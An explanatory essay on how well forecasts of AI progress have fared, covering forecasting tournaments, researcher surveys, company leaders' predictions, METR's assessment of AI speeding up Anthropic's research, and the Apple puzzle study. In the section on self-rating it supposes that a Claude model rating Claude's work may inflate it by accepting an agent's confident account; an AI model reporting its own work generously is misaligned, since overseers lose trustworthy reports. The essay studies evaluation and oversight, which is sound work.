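Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

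Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

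The specialists' lead on AI also looks less impressive next to their record on climate technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists may simply expect technology to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate.

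The tournament didn't show whose views on human extinction deserve more trust, because forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. Its results therefore give little support to people who cite superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk as the verdict of proven experts, or to people who dismiss those estimates because of the superforecasters' Olympiad forecasts.

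More questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Bostrom decides, but the question doesn't specify what standard he should apply.

### AI researchers and the year 2054

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 survey it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts guarded against a skewed sample by leaving risk out of the invitation, paying respondents, and comparing those who replied with those who did not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may still attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

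AI researchers' forecasts varied greatly with the wording of the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that the wording influenced their answers. Grace advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

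Early results had made the researchers look like good forecasters. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey and found that respondents had dated six milestones too early and six too late. An even split is expected when each date marks a 50% chance of reaching the milestone, though the essay later qualifies its favorable assessment.

AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was much further off. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the survey's median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of these seven problems. OpenAI solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, less than two years after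 the survey. Alpöge and Claude settled another in November with a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

A median of 2054 still leaves room for an early success, so the researchers deserve the same allowance as the superforecasters did over the Olympiad. But critics had worried that researchers would be too optimistic about their own field, and optimism can't explain this miss, because the forecast was too late.

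Experts on a newer panel did somewhat better. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly questions scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the AI industry and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This question set a lower bar than the 2024 survey's because substantial help counted, which explains part of the gap between 2040 and 2054.

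Panellists who gave high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". Most panellists who gave low forecasts either did not mention this or dismissed it as corporate talk.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Its 421 respondents mostly came through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes. On RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score, they predicted 1.1 and the best AI scored 1.13. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, they predicted 40% and the result was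 40.7%. The forecasts were too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills (62% predicted, 82% actual), and on OSWorld, which tests computer use (60% predicted, 72.6% actual).

The FrontierMath forecast owed much of its accuracy to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, a year later. Later respondents forecast much higher scores, and were accurate partly because they already knew about o3's result.

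The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier scores were 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is no better than forecasting 50% every time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Respondents also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

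Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared its forecasts, and his own, with events.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
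| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders, and they did so "only a little".

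Todd has a stake in this conclusion. He published *The case for AGI by 2030* in March 2025 and says many readers accused him of falling for company hype, so a finding that the hype was nearly right vindicates him. He does admit embarrassing errors, such as giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027, but these are errors of caution, which are easier for someone accused of exaggeration to admit.

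Todd also chose the questions after he knew how most of them had turned out. The result fell within his stated range for three of his own five formal forecasts. The other two, for a mathematics test and a coding test, were much too low. Epoch AI found that scores on benchmarks of this kind tend to rise together, so the two misses are not independent. Todd leaves out two questions from the AI Digest survey on which forecasters were too high, public concern and the SWE-bench Verified coding test. The survey's respondents are also a counterexample to "almost everyone", since their forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right and was higher than Todd's own forecast for a year later.

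Todd's main point survives these objections for capabilities and revenue. The tournament's organisers set their questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers, and the forecasts were too low on all four AI questions described above. The surveyed researchers also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. These errors do not show that forecasters underestimated AI's effect on the world. Todd himself says that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and that they were right.

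His explanations for his errors are useful to other forecasters. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one held. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a benchmark score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it reaches 32% in two years, while a person who adds two points every six months predicts 10%. No score can keep doubling past 100%, so extending the trend this way only works for low scores. The formula that extended the current trend in the 2022 tournament would have been open to the same errors, since somebody has to choose the scale and the starting date.

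Superforecasters have not always expected the slowest AI progress. In February 2026 the LEAP panel forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test called ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. By July, AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play this down. It argues that the test compares today's AI with human forecasts from 2024, and that many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement.

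A separate contest supports a cautious reading. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question. That difference is far too small to show that the humans were better. The professionals had won by about 20 points a year earlier.

### Company leaders, by name

Todd writes that people would have done pretty well if they had assumed that whatever company leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. This rule of thumb is generous, because it lets a forecast take up to three times as long as promised. A one-year forecast could then take three years, which is a big delay for somebody who planned a budget or a law around it.

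Company leaders do much worse when judged by their own deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions and had settled five by September 2026, one as a hit and four as misses. Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each made one of the four missed predictions. Amodei's was that AI would write 90% of code.

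The ledger's score of one in five is too harsh as a measure of all AI forecasts. It covers the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be extreme. Forecasts with early dates also come due first, so a prediction for 2025 can already be judged, while a prediction of human-level AI within a decade and Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years are still pending. The only correct prediction, on Olympiad gold, came from a bet between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. To take the bet, Yudkowsky only had to think the event more likely than Christiano did.

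The oldest forecast marked wrong in the ledger shows how much the grading rule matters. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. The ledger marks this wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth shows that the advice was bad, but it doesn't test Hinton's forecast, which was that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists.

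Musk's prediction failed much more clearly. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 he said AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At that point, the best models still failed to fix about a fifth of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, which a system smarter than every programmer would have fixed. Under Todd's rule, Musk would have until the end of 2027, but his prediction did not include that extra time.

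Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 is harder to grade because nobody had defined "joining the workforce." Coding agents spread quickly among programmers the following winter, so on a generous reading the forecast came true a few months late in one profession. But AI was helping with under 6% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and helping with tasks is not the same as joining the workforce, so it is fair to say the forecast missed for the economy as a whole.

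Hassabis came closest on a hard question. The eighteen months he gave in January 2025 ended in July 2026, and OpenAI solved the problem he had in mind, Navier–Stokes, that September. His forecast about his own company was wrong, but the panellists who took his remark as a sign that the problem was within reach judged better than those who dismissed it. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also forecast rapid progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

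In January 2025 Amodei made his best-known forecast, that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". The forecast is open until 31 December 2027. It is far more demanding than the one he made in a 2023 interview, which was about a system that would seem like a "generally well educated human" over an hour's conversation. Chatbots now come close to that. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* treated the two forecasts as the same and found the new date suspicious, because Amodei had said in 2023 that something much like AGI was two to three years away, and in 2025 it still seemed to be. If "almost all things" includes physical work such as nursing and plumbing, Amodei will probably be wrong. If it covers only work done on a computer, he could be right, but he would have to specify that before the deadline for the forecast to count as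 correct.

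## The claim that AI is speeding up AI research

Amodei, the AI 2027 team and most other people who expect superintelligence within a few years rely on the claim that AI is already speeding up AI research. If it is, each generation of models helps people build the next one sooner. Good described this feedback loop in 1965, and researchers now call it recursive self-improvement. AI companies hold the best evidence and publish little of it. "Speeding up AI research" can refer to four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the speed of a programmer, the speed of a whole research team, and the speed at which AI itself improves.

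### From lines of code to better AI

Take an imaginary company where AI writes 90% of the code. Its programmers used to spend 30% of their time writing code, and the rest reading it, planning, testing and talking to colleagues. If AI cuts the writing time by 90% and changes nothing else, a job takes 73% as long as before, so the programmers are 1.37 times as fast. The general rule is Amdahl's law:

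$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of time a task used to take, *s* is how many times faster the task has become, and *S* is the overall speed-up. Even if the code appeared instantly, these programmers would be only 1.43 times as fast as before.

If programming is half of the research team's work, then by the same rule the team becomes 1.16 times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistants don't supply it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. The pace of discovery then rises only with the square root of the team's speed, so discovery becomes 1.08 times as fast. AI models also improve because companies train them with more computing power each year. If better algorithms account for half of all progress,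 overall progress becomes 1.04 times as fast.

| Quantity | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | – | 90% |
| Speed of a programmer | Writing code took 30% of the time | 1.37 times |
| Speed of the research team | Programming is half of the work | 1.16 times |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour and experiments matter equally | 1.08 times |
| Speed of overall AI progress | Algorithms supply half of all progress | 1.04 times |

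Cotra applies the same reasoning in reverse. She estimates that to double the speed of overall progress, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and a team would have to work roughly 4 to 9 times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, clearly defines such a number. AI makes a company's staff four times as fast if the company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to swap them for staff who do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

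The figures in the table are invented, and a real company's could be much higher. AI can help with planning and analysis as well as code, and faster coding changes what people attempt. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a researcher at Anthropic said colleagues used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. So two companies in which AI writes 90% of the code could differ enormously in how fast their research moves, and an outsider can't tell which is faster from that percentage alone.

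### METR's trials of programmers

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, ran the best-known experiment on programmers in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each job, because developers might otherwise have saved AI for the easy jobs and made it look more useful than it was.

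AI increased the developers' working time by 19%, a result that *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* repeats. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who often had knowledge of their code that the model lacked, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers now. METR's next attempt, in February 2026, found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that METR considered these numbers too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. That problem gets worse as the tools improve, since a fair trial needs people to work without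 them. In August, Kokotajlo used several kinds of evidence to estimate that AI makes coding about twice as fast.

Companies have relied more on asking their staff. In seven months, the average speed-up reported by Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25 times to 4 times. Anthropic said it took the higher figure seriously, but Redwood Research considered a true fourfold speed-up of the whole team very unlikely. If the employees overestimated as much as METR's developers had, the true speed-up would be about 2.7 times. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies, but, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues argue, overestimation could explain the rise only if it had grown too.

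METR (2026) judged that a survey Anthropic had cited in a February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its wording, its coarse answer options and the difficulty of getting accurate self-reports. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not repeat that complaint and had no objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it still asked for larger samples and better questions.

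### The 90% forecast

In March 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. By September 2025 AI was writing far less than 90% of code across the industry.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May. Its October securities filing put the share for September at over 90%. That was 18 months after the forecast, three times the longest period Amodei had allowed. The figure also covered only one company, which sells coding tools and uses them more than almost anyone. Alphabet put the AI-generated share of new code at Google at 50% in 2026. Amodei was right about the direction and much closer than people who thought the idea absurd, but his forecast missed its deadline.

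People also changed the figure as they repeated it. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) points out that a widely shared post turned 80% of code into a claim that 80% of engineers had "moved to agents". The Decoder's headline about the June document put the share at over 90%, while Tom's Hardware and others gave more than 80%.

The amount of code grew even faster than AI's share of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. According to the October filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. No company has claimed that its research is 45 times as fast. AI can write longer code than a person would for the same task, and it can write tests and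 tools that nobody would otherwise have written.

Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited the June figures and that Anthropic published them days after it filed to go public. The October filing deserves somewhat more trust, since companies can face legal trouble for misleading investors. But even an accurate count of code doesn't measure how much faster research is going.

### A model's rating of its own work

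Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models sorted the work by how much of it AI had led.

Having a Claude model rate Claude's contribution is practical because people could not read everything that thousands of AI agents do in a month. But the model may rate that contribution generously, for example by taking an agent's confident account of its work at face value. The rise in the ratings is more informative than their level, provided that the raters and the rules stayed the same. To check the ratings, an outsider would need a random sample of the work, rated by people who did not know the model's ratings.

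Even if the 26% figure is accurate, we can't calculate the speed-up from it alone. If Claude did 26% of the work without using anyone's time and made no difference to the rest, the team would be 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law. The speed-up would be larger if Claude also helped with the other 74%, and smaller if people spent much of their day correcting it.

Lifland and colleagues have extended the trend anyway, and calculate that it would lead to a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. They assume that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude took on first. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, so the automated share could level off well before 100%.

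### METR's November assessment

The strongest evidence comes from outside evaluators whom Anthropic allowed to work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

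Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR fitted one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since, and compared their slopes.

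| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Placing tasks of different difficulty on a single scale adds a larger uncertainty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the published scores alone can't rule out a speed-up of only 10%. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

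METR's estimate that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is even less certain, because a company might speed up for other reasons. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several after an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores. The company might have been catching up with its rivals, or might have made one unusually large increase in computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

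If AI causes 80% of the extra speed, a doubling of the overall pace means that AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. The measured speedup of 1.9 gives about 1.7, the figure that led the AI 2027 team to move its forecasts to 2027. If the true speedup is 1.4, AI alone makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that people underrate the finding. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She therefore raises her estimate of how much AI must speed up the team from 4–9 times to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's employees had said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good.

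The match with the poll is weaker support than it looks. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, which means a team would have to work 6.3 times as fast to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour had a weight of 70%, the team would have to work 3.7 times as fast, and if it had a weight of 30%, 21 times as fast, so almost any poll result between 4 and 20 would have seemed to fit. The employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

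Cotra writes in the subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's data cover one change of pace and don't show whether, or how quickly, a second doubling would follow. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though some researchers described early signs that AI soon might.

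News coverage left out much of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, began by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR had compared the pace with that of a 19-month period and limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, where a tester can mark the answer right or wrong. How much faster AI is improving at work without clear answers remains unknown.

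### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could name the missing subjects, which include intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because other developers could use it to go faster. This is plausible, since a list of what speeds up research would help a rival, but a company with weak evidence could give the same reason.

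METR did not see everything either. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR studied records of unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

A dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows how a public statement can leave out important uncertainty. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this to investors. The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that the speed-up might already have passed 2. METR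 calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

The figure of 1.97 is below 2, but the uncertainty is so large that a reader who learned only that would have been misled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In this case, the evaluator's access gave the public information it could not have worked out from Anthropic's statements.

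Outsiders can check the scores of models that Anthropic has released. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these scores are consistent with progress jumping once, with the Mythos model, and then continuing at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less likely, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders therefore lack the data that best distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration. They will be able to test this later, because if METR is right, the scores of released models should keep rising at about twice the old rate through 2027. That test will be imperfect, since the best models now get nearly everything right on many benchmarks.

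Until then, readers have to rely on METR's word, and Bayes' rule shows how much it should change their minds. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that progress at Anthropic has about doubled. Suppose also that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real, and 10% of the time if it were not, through honest error or because Anthropic had shown it an unrepresentative selection of evidence. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the 20% to 67%. Even if the hidden evidence were a thousand times more likely given a real doubling, the reader should still use a ratio of 8, because they have only METR's report of it. Someone who reran the Lean check of the Riemann proof did not have to rely on anyone's report in this way.

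METR has some claim to credibility. It publicly criticised Anthropic's survey in May and its choice of words in August, and it revealed how much the company had redacted. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not just confirming what it already believed. METR also disclosed reasons to doubt its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future by criticising redactions.

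More evaluators would help, and Anthropic plans to bring them in from several organisations. But if the company chose what all of them saw, their agreement would be weaker evidence than a likelihood ratio of 8 for each would suggest. Anthropic's own agreement adds little because it has interests on both sides. Fast progress appeals to investors, but admitting to it brings the company closer to its own safety threshold.

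A committee of the British House of Commons has also asked to see the unredacted assessment. Writing for Anthropic on 4 December 2026, White (2026) refused, but broadly accepted METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions make the work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material but no reason to keep it from the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Members of Parliament would need expert help to judge the assessment, but they would be readers Anthropic had not chosen.

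## "The Illusion of Thinking" and forecasts that progress would stall

Claims from people who doubt that superintelligence is near have to pass the same tests. Their best-known experiment, which Apple researchers published in June 2025 as "The Illusion of Thinking", is open to outside checks, unlike METR's assessment of Anthropic. The paper describes its puzzles, prompts and scoring rules in enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment, and critics began doing so within days.

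### Four puzzles of adjustable difficulty

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested large reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of "thoughts" before they answer. The Apple team distrusted scores on mathematics exams because a model may have seen the questions during training. They used puzzles instead, so they could raise the difficulty one piece at a time while keeping the rules the same.

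In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so three disks need 7 and ten need 1,023. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near a rival agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks lettered blocks into a given order.

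The team asked each model for a complete list of moves and counted an attempt as a failure if it included even one illegal move. They ran each model 25 times at each level and let the main models write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but as the puzzles got harder still, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles and almost none with nine disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Including a solution method in the prompt made no real difference. "The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental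 barriers to generalizable reasoning", but also called the puzzles "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

Newspapers and critics were less careful. The Guardian's *Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems* (2025) said below its headline that the paper raised doubts about the race to human-level AI. TechSpot titled its article *AI flunks logic test*. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" to large language models (LLMs). He argued that if a billion-dollar system can't solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon solved with AI in 1957, the chances of such models reaching AGI "seem truly remote". Marcus conceded that many people also fail the puzzle with eight disks, but replied that people invented computers for exactly this kind of tedious work, and that an AGI should be at least as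 reliable as a computer.

### Impossible puzzles and long answers

The most embarrassing mistake was in River Crossing. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people. The Apple team had set such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. The team dropped these cases in a revised version, explaining that from six pairs upwards the need for a bigger boat "fundamentally changes the problem structure", which understates the problem because the puzzles had no solution. They were right, however, that the models had already failed with three pairs.

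Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit. In an early draft, Lawsen assumed that a model restated its entire list of moves at every step, which would exhaust the 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where the models' accuracy collapsed. Commenters objected that models don't write this way, and Lawsen corrected the calculation to about ten tokens per move, which gives the third column below.

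| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake if each move is 99% reliable | Same, at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 | 0.03% |

The limit on length therefore explains the failures from 13 disks upwards, which the Apple team have since removed from the paper, but not the collapse at eight. Lawsen also argued that models sometimes choose to stop early, and one did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But with eight disks the models typically made an illegal move around move 40 or 50, when they had plenty of room left.

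The last two columns suggest a simpler explanation. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting *M* moves right in a row is $p^M$. A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong will usually solve the five-disk puzzle and almost never solve the ten-disk one. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move is the same.

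The Apple team tried to rule out this kind of explanation by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and the model still collapsed at eight disks. The test is weak evidence because that setting makes a model's mistakes repeatable but doesn't remove them. Two of the team's other observations are stronger evidence, because a constant error rate would not produce them. Claude got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, and in River Crossing it went wrong at about move 4.

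Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The two sides disagree about what counts as solving the puzzle. The Apple team replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a teacher testing whether students can integrate by hand learns nothing from one who uses software. They have a point about the Tower of Hanoi, a standard programming exercise. But anyone who had to list 32,767 moves would write a program, and a model that does so has failed only to list the moves by hand.

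### Two replications and a million moves

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's reasoning model. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The hardest cases were those with very few valid routes, not those with the most pairs.

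In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play one move at a time. A program blocked illegal moves and showed the position after each legal one. The models collapsed even earlier, mostly because they got stuck in loops. The study was small, with a single run per setting, but its result agrees with the Spanish team's. The Hanoi finding in "The Illusion of Thinking", that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure on their own, held up after both attempts to remove its supposed causes.

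Five months after the Apple paper, a different arrangement carried out a very long one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without one mistake. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model with no reasoning mode. Each call to the model covered a single move and included only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. Several calls answered the same question until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, and the system threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and a lead of *k* votes decides, the chance that the vote is right is at least

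$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

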